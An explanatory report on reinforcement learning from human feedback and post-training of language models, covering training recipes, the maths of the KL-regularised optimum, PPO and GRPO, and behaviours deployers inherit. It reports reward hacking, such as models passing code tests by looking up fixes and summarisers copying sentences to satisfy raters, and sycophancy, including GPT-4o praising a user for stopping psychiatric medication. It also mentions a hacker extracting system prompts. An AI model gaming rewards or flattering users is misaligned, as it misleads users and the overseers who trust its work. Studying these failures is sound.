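# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in foundation models, and what it means for those who fine-tune them

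## How a foundation model is trained before release

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. The foundation models in this report are language models, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every token that might come next. Repeatedly picking a next token and adding it to the text produces an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one step in training these models. People compare answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to score any answer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

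The original developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, trains the model and decides what to release. An outside developer trains a released model further for its own purposes. For example, a hospital group might train one to summarise notes in its house format. The deployer is whoever makes a model available to users, whether or not it has been fine-tuned, and an outside developer often deploys its own model. The outside developer starts with weights that still reflect everything the original developer did, but it usually lacks a full account of that work.

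### From raw text to an assistant

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The model is trained on web pages, books, papers and code, and its weights are adjusted at each position to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Xiaomi, a Chinese company, pre-trained its open model MiMo-V2-Flash on 22 trillion tokens of general text, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Mid-training keeps the same objective but changes the mix of text. Xiaomi's next 4 trillion tokens were weighted towards code, with about 5% synthetic reasoning data, and a final trillion extended the length of text the model can handle at once to roughly 260,000 tokens.

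Pre-training and mid-training produce the base model. Microsoft AI used 30 trillion tokens for pre-training and 3.55 trillion for mid-training on *MAI-Thinking-1*, a reasoning model released in June 2026. It notes that these stages give a model broad knowledge without specifying how it should behave.

Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, shows the difference between a base model and a post-trained one with the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with similar text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained from that base, replies with a full sentence naming Bush, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops. Both models identify the president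 correctly, but only the post-trained one responds to the text as a question.

Post-training is everything that happens after the base model is trained. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the text is very different. In 2022 people wrote the example answers, whereas Xiaomi's own specialised models generated the millions of answers in its SFT data.

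Preference training only requires someone who can recognise a good answer, which for a tactful refusal or a well-judged summary is much easier than writing one, as SFT requires. In RLHF, a reward model learns from comparisons between answers to give each one a score. The language model then trains against that score, with a penalty based on KL divergence for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers. Preference training strongly influences the model's tone, length, formatting and the line between helping and refusing.

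Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use a judge. The model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task many times, a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the tests, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Most of the recent gains in reasoning come from this method. The model can still find ways to pass the check without solving the task. While training the software-engineering specialist described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA had to delete all later history from the code repositories and block downloads from GitHub so that the model could not look up the official fix.

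Researchers still disagree about how much post-training creates new abilities and how much it draws out those the base model already has. Lambert argues that the base model sets the limit and that post-training has so far served to reach it. He leaves open whether very large reinforcement learning runs go beyond that limit.

### Robots, Atari and GPT-2

RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents to pursue goals that a person can recognise but would struggle to write as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per choice. A reward model was trained to predict their choices while the agent learned to maximise the predicted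 reward. Judgements on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour were enough for most of the robotics and Atari tasks, and the backflip took about an hour of human time. People had to keep comparing clips throughout training because the agent could learn to exploit errors in a fixed reward model.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Labellers chose the best of four continuations. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to change the model's style, and people then preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising took 60,000 choices, and the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers preferred these summaries to reference summaries written by humans, but not to a baseline that took the article's first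 three sentences. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers seem to have used it as a quick check for accuracy. The models had therefore learned to pass that check, and the same risk exists in every later version of the method.

### InstructGPT

The recipe that the field then copied came from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a base model, and hired about 40 contractors. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. The work had three steps:

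1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset held about 13,000 training prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict which answer of each pair the contractor had placed higher.
3. On 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all, the model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO pushed the weights towards higher scores, with the penalty for drifting away from the model of step 1.

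Training the largest model through steps 1 and 3 took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples. One of the team's illustrations makes the reason plain. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, and InstructGPT began the story. (The team picked the prompt for effect, but not the outputs.)

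Such a comparison could favour InstructGPT in two obvious ways, and the team tested both. The test prompts came from people already using instruction-following models, so the team also tried prompts written for GPT-3, with much the same result. The judges might also have been the people whose preferences the model had learned, so a separate group of labellers who had produced no training data judged the outputs too, and they agreed with the first group. The experiment can't show that anyone else shared the labellers' preferences. The labellers were contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time and followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written.

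The rate of made-up information also fell, from 41% to 21%, on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text. Measures of social bias did not improve.

The preference step also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing ordinary pre-training updates into step 3, so that the model was still trained on next-token prediction while it was optimised for the reward. The declines shrank on every dataset and the HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's, but scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation still lagged. Strengthening the penalty for drift worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores. Mixing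 in pre-training updates requires the original pre-training data, which OpenAI had but outside developers generally don't.

### How the recipe has moved since

Developers have kept most of the components of InstructGPT's training but rearranged them, in a sequence that Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. For Llama 2, released in July 2023, Meta ran the preference loop over several rounds, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Each round began with rejection sampling and then moved to PPO. In rejection sampling, the model generates several answers and is trained on those the reward model scores highest. For Llama 3, a year later, Meta ran six rounds and dropped PPO. The reward model was used only to filter answers for SFT, which was followed by DPO.

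In November 2024, Ai2's Tülu 3 settled on a simpler order of SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. OLMo 3 kept that order a year later and added reasoning. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert and Timbers discuss these recipes, which both had worked on at Ai2. Lambert attributes the simplicity largely to Ai2's size, since it could not staff a complicated process as Meta could.

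DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, shifted the emphasis to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The Chinese developer DeepSeek first ran reinforcement learning on the base model without SFT, to get reasoning started. It then built the released model in four stages: a small SFT stage, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, another SFT stage on the best resulting answers, and a final round of reinforcement learning. Around this time, DPO largely disappeared from the leading training recipes, and preferences became one reward among many in the reinforcement learning stage. Timbers suspects that this was partly due to fashion. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super kept a traditional RLHF stage and, on his reading of its report, gained a great deal from it.

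By 2026, the problem was that one model had to learn too many things at once. Xiaomi's team describes a see-saw, in which improving one skill makes another worse. To address this, the team gave the model a general SFT stage, trained a separate specialist from it for each domain, and then merged the specialists into one student by on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes an answer and the specialist for that domain (the "teacher") scores each token. The reward is positive if the teacher was more likely than the student to write that token, and negative if the teacher was less likely. DeepSeek had already trained six specialists for its V3.2 model in late 2025, and used SFT and one large mixed reinforcement learning run to merge them. For V3.2's successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company replaced the mixed run with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers.

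Merging works well, with exceptions that a deployer would notice. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, the student's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rises from 89.3 to 94.1, slightly above its best teacher, but its score on a creative writing benchmark falls from 90.1 to 86.2. NVIDIA ran two rounds with more than ten teachers for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. It found that teachers with very different training histories don't merge cleanly unless the student first gets a little SFT on the teacher's kind of data. The student scored 46.7 on an office work benchmark with this warm-up and 35.3 without it, while the teacher scored 49.5. The warm-up made almost no difference on a very hard general knowledge exam. NVIDIA's explanation is that a teacher grading the student's own attempts can't easily pass on reasoning that the student rarely attempts.

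Developers have not settled on how to compare the teacher and student models. DeepSeek compares them across the whole vocabulary at each token, because an estimate from only the token actually written takes less compute but often makes training unstable. NVIDIA tried the fuller comparison and got worse results on some tasks. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a November model with four teachers, uses the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest into a single category. The basic design has spread despite these differences, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists other models that use some version of it.

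These recipes still include RLHF, often to train a single specialist. The chat teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra went through several rounds of it. NVIDIA also mixed RLHF data into the training of the instruction-following teacher, to keep that model from learning only what its narrow training tasks rewarded. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the newest recipe in the family. The larger model gets SFT, RLVR, RLHF and then distillation from specialists, one of them for alignment, while the smaller Lightning gets only SFT and RLVR. Two models released together under one name can therefore have had quite different preference training.

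For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft instead trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for agentic coding, and one for helpfulness and safety. It merged them through plain supervised fine-tuning on their collected answers, then used a light round of reinforcement learning to improve safety and style and reduce needless refusals. Helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the examples in the merging data but only 2% of the tokens, because the other examples contain long reasoning traces. The team had to include some science and coding problems in the final round because the model's reasoning slowly deteriorated without them. Even the original developer, with all its training data, has to monitor a model's other abilities when adjusting its manners.

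### Who does the judging now

InstructGPT's comparisons all came from people. No reliable figure exists for the human share of feedback in today's models, because developers describe the kinds of feedback they use but seldom say how much of each. Lambert says that much of what is still called human feedback now comes from AI. In the Interconnects conversation, he makes a well-informed guess, based only on what is openly known, that developers still use some human preference data but that synthetic data now matters far more.

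Most of the individual reports describe using language models to produce preference data or to score answers. For OLMo 3, Ai2 built preference pairs from the answers of a larger and a smaller model in the same family, treating the larger model's answer as the better one. Xiaomi uses a strong language model to score helpfulness and safety against written rubrics. DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models, which need a lot of human annotation, and trained the language model itself to judge answers against rubrics. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this required only a minimal set of human annotations.

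Microsoft AI is the one partial exception. It trained its reward model exclusively on human preferences, but it also uses AI judges and checkable rewards. In one audit, the reward model gave a middling or better score to 87.8% of the answers that broke Microsoft's safety policy, so an answer that fails the AI safety judge now receives the minimum reward, however well it reads.

People are still involved, but earlier in the process. They write the rubrics and policies, choose the prompts, and supply the smaller sets of judgements from which the AI judges learn. "RLHF" has become a loose label for all this, but "preference training" is a better one because it covers comparisons made by either people or AI.

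### What an outside developer starts from

An outside developer sees only one or two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from these stages. NVIDIA publishes both the base and post-trained versions of its Nemotron 3.5 models, along with much of the training data. Other providers release only the post-trained model, or offer fine-tuning through a paid service without releasing the weights.

There are two common ways to train a model further. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes several times as much memory as running the model, and produces a complete new copy. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA learns two thin tables of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The two thin tables contain about 131,000 numbers,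 under 1% as many. The addition fits in a small file, and removing it restores the released model exactly. While the addition is in use, it changes the model's answers like any other training, so freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that the preference-trained behaviour is preserved.

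## How preference training changes a model's answers

Preference training changes how often a model gives each of its possible answers. A short calculation shows that even if raters (the people or models that compare answers) only mildly prefer one kind of answer, the trained model can end up giving almost no other kind.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison records only which of two answers won, but training needs a number for each answer. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

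$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.5 gives 62%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg, and the model can reply with a numbered list, a paragraph or a single sentence, with scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Raters then choose the list over the paragraph 62% of the time and over the sentence 73% of the time, which is a modest preference for the list.

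The reward model has to learn such scores from the comparisons. It often starts as a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe. For each pair, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the list 0.5 above the paragraph, the loss is 0.47 when the rater chose the list and 0.97 when the rater chose the paragraph. Over many pairs, the average loss is lowest when the predicted share of wins matches the actual share. A 62% majority therefore produces a score gap of about 0.5, and a 99% majority produces a gap of about 4.6.

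Only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt matter. Adding 10 to every answer's score changes neither the predicted choices nor, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, the model that would best meet the training objective. The scores also don't show how raters disagree. A 62% majority for lists could mean that every rater leans slightly towards them, or that 62% of raters always want lists and 38% never do. The Bradley-Terry model assigns the same difference in score in both cases.

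### The objective and its optimum

Training for reward alone would push the model towards whatever scores highest, including answers that the reward model overrates. The penalty for drift uses the KL divergence between the model in training, $\pi$, and the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the SFT model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

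The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer equally often. It grows as the new model puts more weight on answers that the starting model rarely gave. RLHF then maximises the expected reward minus the divergence, averaged over prompts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The developer chooses $\beta$, which sets how heavily the model is penalized for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives the list with probability 0.2, the paragraph with 0.5 and the sentence with 0.3, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The unchanged model has an expected reward of 0.45 and no penalty. Always giving the list yields a reward of 1, but the divergence is $\log(1/0.2)$, or 1.61, and subtracting 0.25 times that leaves a net value of 0.60. The best mixture of the three answers has a net value of 0.68.

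Finding that mixture takes one rearrangement. For a single prompt, the reward and the penalty combine into one sum:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}$$

Now define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

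The sum then equals $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof, although its $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.

The optimum multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. For the egg question with $\beta$ at 0.25, the list's 0.2 becomes $0.2 \times e^4 = 10.92$, the paragraph's 0.5 becomes $0.5 \times e^2 = 3.69$, and the sentence's 0.3 stays at 0.3. Dividing each by their total, 14.91, gives the fifth column below.

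| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered list | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Paragraph | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Single sentence | 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.00007 |

At a $\beta$ of 0.1, users see the list 98% of the time, although only 62% of judgements favoured it over the paragraph. Those judgements amount to odds of 1.65 to 1 for the list. Training at a $\beta$ of 1 multiplies the model's original odds of giving the list by 1.65. At 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.65 to the tenth power, about 148, which is what a 99.3% majority would produce at a $\beta$ of 1. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards.

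### Does the optimum have to be narrow?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the narrowing comes from the objective itself. The objective turns linear gaps in reward into exponential gaps in probability, so at a $\beta$ of 0.001 the target is in effect a single answer. A better training algorithm would only bring the model closer to that target. They also point out that two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model, at any $\beta$. If a mathematics problem has a common correct solution and a rare one, and both earn the same reward, weakening the KL penalty does not make the rare one more likely relative to the common one. They propose raising the reward for good answers that the starting model seldom gives.

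*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that every answer with a nonzero starting probability keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum, and treats this as a guarantee against collapse. The proof is correct, but the remaining probability can be too small to matter to users. In the egg example, with a $\beta$ of 0.1, about one user in 15,000 would see the single sentence.

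Preference training doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that whether the optimum is more concentrated than human answers depends on the reward, the starting model and the human answers. If a model begins by writing paragraphs 90% of the time and lists 10%, the same mild preference for lists at a $\beta$ of 0.25 produces a more even mix of 55% paragraphs and 45% lists. Preference training narrows a model most when raters favour something it already does often. Researchers have measured losses of diversity in released models. The same arithmetic can also amplify a slight preference for flattery.

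*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each round of training starts from the previous round's model, $k$ rounds with the same $\beta$ and the same reward have the same optimum as one round at $\beta/k$. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ therefore have the optimum shown in the last column of the table. In the paper's experiments, repeated rounds and a lower $\beta$ gave matching reward model scores, but the true reward was significantly higher with repeated rounds, so the two methods can produce different models in practice. An outside developer who runs preference training on a released model is also adding a round, and the new factors multiply probabilities that the original developer has already shifted.

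### How PPO and GRPO approach the optimum

Developers can't calculate $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible answers of just 20 tokens. DPO avoids the sum by rearranging the formula so that $Z$ cancels out. Reinforcement learning avoids it by sampling answers, then making the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

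PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, is the algorithm that InstructGPT used. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for tasks such as simulated robotics and Atari games. Applied to a language model, one cycle runs as follows:

1. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The score usually arrives at the last token, while the KL penalty applies at every token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Each token's penalty is $\beta$ times the difference between its log-probability under the current model and under the starting model.
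3. A further network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between what the answer earned and what the value model predicted is the token's advantage.
4. An update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

PPO reuses each batch for several updates, which can push the model too far. To limit this, it tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a token's new probability and its probability when the model wrote the batch, and maximises

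$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the clip function holds $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a good token that started at a probability of 0.10 earns no further credit once it passes 0.12. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

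Clipping limits how much the model changes on each batch, but thousands of small changes can still add up to a large one. Only the KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from the starting model.

The value model is typically about as large as the language model, so PPO needs a lot of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value model. The language model writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that work), and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds the KL penalty separately instead of subtracting it from the reward. DeepSeek later also used GRPO to align a general model with human preferences, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

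Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it can give a trivial difference in reward as much weight as a large one. Suppose four answers to the egg question score 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If they had scored 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48, the advantages would be the same. When every answer in the group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from prompts that it always solves or always fails, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes.

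*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO still multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its advantage, but the factor is no longer $e^{r/\beta}$. In groups of two, only the order of the rewards matters, not their size. The paper concludes that at a $\beta$ of 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath* and the default in a popular training library from Hugging Face, the reward may largely override the starting model. An outside developer who copies $\beta$ from a PPO recipe into GRPO therefore isn't reproducing the same trade-off. Using the standard KL penalty and subtracting the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation restores the exponential formula.

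### Where practice departs from the formula

The formula describes the model that training would produce with unlimited time, samples and capacity. Real runs stop earlier, so a model may remain far from a concentrated optimum. They also use a limited set of prompts and sample only a few answers to each, and an answer that is never sampled gets no reward.

The exponential magnifies errors in the reward model along with everything else. In the egg example, suppose the reward model wrongly gives the single sentence a score of 1.2 instead of 0. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the optimal model would then give that sentence 92% of the time, although raters like it least. Such errors become more likely as training goes on. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses a set-up in which the reward model learns from answers written by the starting model or a mixture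 of models, but then scores answers from a model that changes during training. Optimising too hard for a flawed score is known as over-optimisation, and the KL penalty is partly a defence against it.

The formula also treats every prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one kind of prompt changes its answers to others. The reinforcement learning in *DeepSeekMath* used only questions related to two English mathematics benchmarks, yet scores rose on every benchmark tested, including Chinese ones. By contrast, InstructGPT's preference training made the model worse at translating French. A developer can't detect these side effects from the reward, which is measured only on prompts in the training set.

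### Does post-training add anything new?

The optimum multiplies existing probabilities, so an answer that starts at exactly zero stays there. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, however, so in practice preference training is limited by which answers turn up in sampling. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, an answer with a starting probability of one in a million and a reward one point above all the others would rise to about 2% at the optimum, but 64 samples per prompt would almost never include it. Over many rounds, training can make a rare step common, and later samples can then include answers that build on it. Repeated selection could in this way produce an ability that the base model never visibly had.

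Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, made the best-known case that fine-tuning selects from what a model can already do. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. People judged its answers to 300 test prompts at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time.

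This is good evidence that a small dataset can produce a capable assistant, but weaker evidence that larger-scale post-training adds nothing, since people preferred GPT-4 outright in the other 57% of cases. The model also responded safely to only six of ten test prompts with malicious intent, after training on 13 examples with harmful or toxic requests.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compares a base model with its chat version token by token. The team had Llama 2's chat model answer 1,000 prompts, then checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly words such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry", and the differences shrank as the answer went on. The team then prompted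 base models, without further training, using a system message and three examples in an assistant's style. In the team's tests, this method, called URIAL, matched or beat the fine-tuned Mistral 7B and the RLHF-trained 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The percentages understate how much behaviour changed. The base model only continued text that the chat model had begun, so it never set the direction of the answer. Opening with "Sure" instead of "Sorry" changes one token, but it can determine whether the user gets an answer or a refusal. In addition, the chat models in two of the study's three pairs had been trained only with SFT. Much of the evidence therefore concerns fine-tuning in general rather than preference training.

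Critics have mostly tested skills that require more than style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on the LIMA examples with the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a particular task. The task examples worked far better on mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), calls the hypothesis wrong and cites an Ai2 model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 after the team updated its post-training and left most of the pre-training unchanged. Both results show that post-training can do more than a thousand stylish examples achieve, but they don't show that the base model lacked the extra skill.

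Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replace the word with a measurement, the length of the shortest program that brings a given model to a given score on a task. This length includes any prompt, training data or added weights in the program. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, took the base model Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, none of the three base models they tested scored above 29.6%.

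The base version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference to the score. On this account, post-training mainly shortens the program needed to reach a model's abilities. Lambert, whom the paper lists among the critics, said in 2026 that this matches his intuition.

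One result fits the paper's argument less well. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%, and none of the programs the team tried got the base model that far. Post-training may have added something, but there are two other possible explanations. A shorter or better program might exist that nobody has found, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that SmolLM3's post-training data included GSM8K's training questions.

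Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is a harder test, because the model can practise at length. In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised majority-vote accuracy over many attempts, but not the share of problems on which at least one attempt succeeded. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. DeepSeek thought its simple sampling and familiar training questions might partly explain this result. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, describe a frequent pattern in which single-attempt accuracy rises while success over many attempts falls. The formula would predict this if the model settles on one approach to a problem and drops rarer ones that sometimes worked.

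These results fit selection, but they don't establish a limit on what longer runs can achieve. According to Lambert, Ai2's Olmo 3.1 was still improving when its team stopped a reinforcement learning run after about 28 days on 224 GPUs. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the gap between base and chat models is stylistic, but finds that differences in reasoning may go beyond style.

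The case for selection is strongest for the behaviour that preference training most directly targets. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment that changed only the final step, where a base model turns its internal state into token probabilities. This reproduced the aligned model's gains in safety and its lower toxicity, but not its performance on mathematics or truthfulness. The refusals and careful tone that a deployer relies on may therefore need only a shallow change to the model. The experiment didn't test whether further training can remove these behaviours as easily.

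## Behaviour that deployers inherit from preference training

The model learns whatever raters like in an answer, including qualities that nobody meant to reward, and deployers inherit all of it. Newer evidence suggests that several of the behaviours below come from SFT, although preference training is usually blamed for them. An outside developer who wants to change a behaviour needs to know which stage produced it, because the two stages use different data.

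### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, even when it is wrong or unwise. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In one test, the user doubted a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also reviewed the same piece of writing more warmly when the user claimed to like it.

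The team then looked for a cause in Anthropic's comparison data. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, and both raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Optimisation can amplify even a small bias, as it did with the mild preference for lists in the egg example. But preference training can't be the only cause, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and only some forms of sycophancy grew during that stage.

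OpenAI produced the best-known case of sycophancy in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within days, users were sharing conversations in which the model praised trivial messages extravagantly and congratulated someone for stopping psychiatric medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, the adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

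OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline tests looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the model liked it, and the company gave more weight to their reaction. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

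A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator instead blamed wording in the system prompt used before the rollback, and claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after it (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's emergency edit shows that the prompt affected the behaviour, but not that it was the cause, because an instruction can suppress behaviour learned in training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, promised changes to both training and system prompts.

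Current models are still agreeable. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) collected first responses from 102 models made by 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and had another language model count the considerations for and against the user's plan. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average, with no trend over time. The count doesn't separate flattery from deserved support, and some of the plans were presumably good. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Gemini's average sycophancy rose from 1.43 in version 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. The rise was statistically clear but small.

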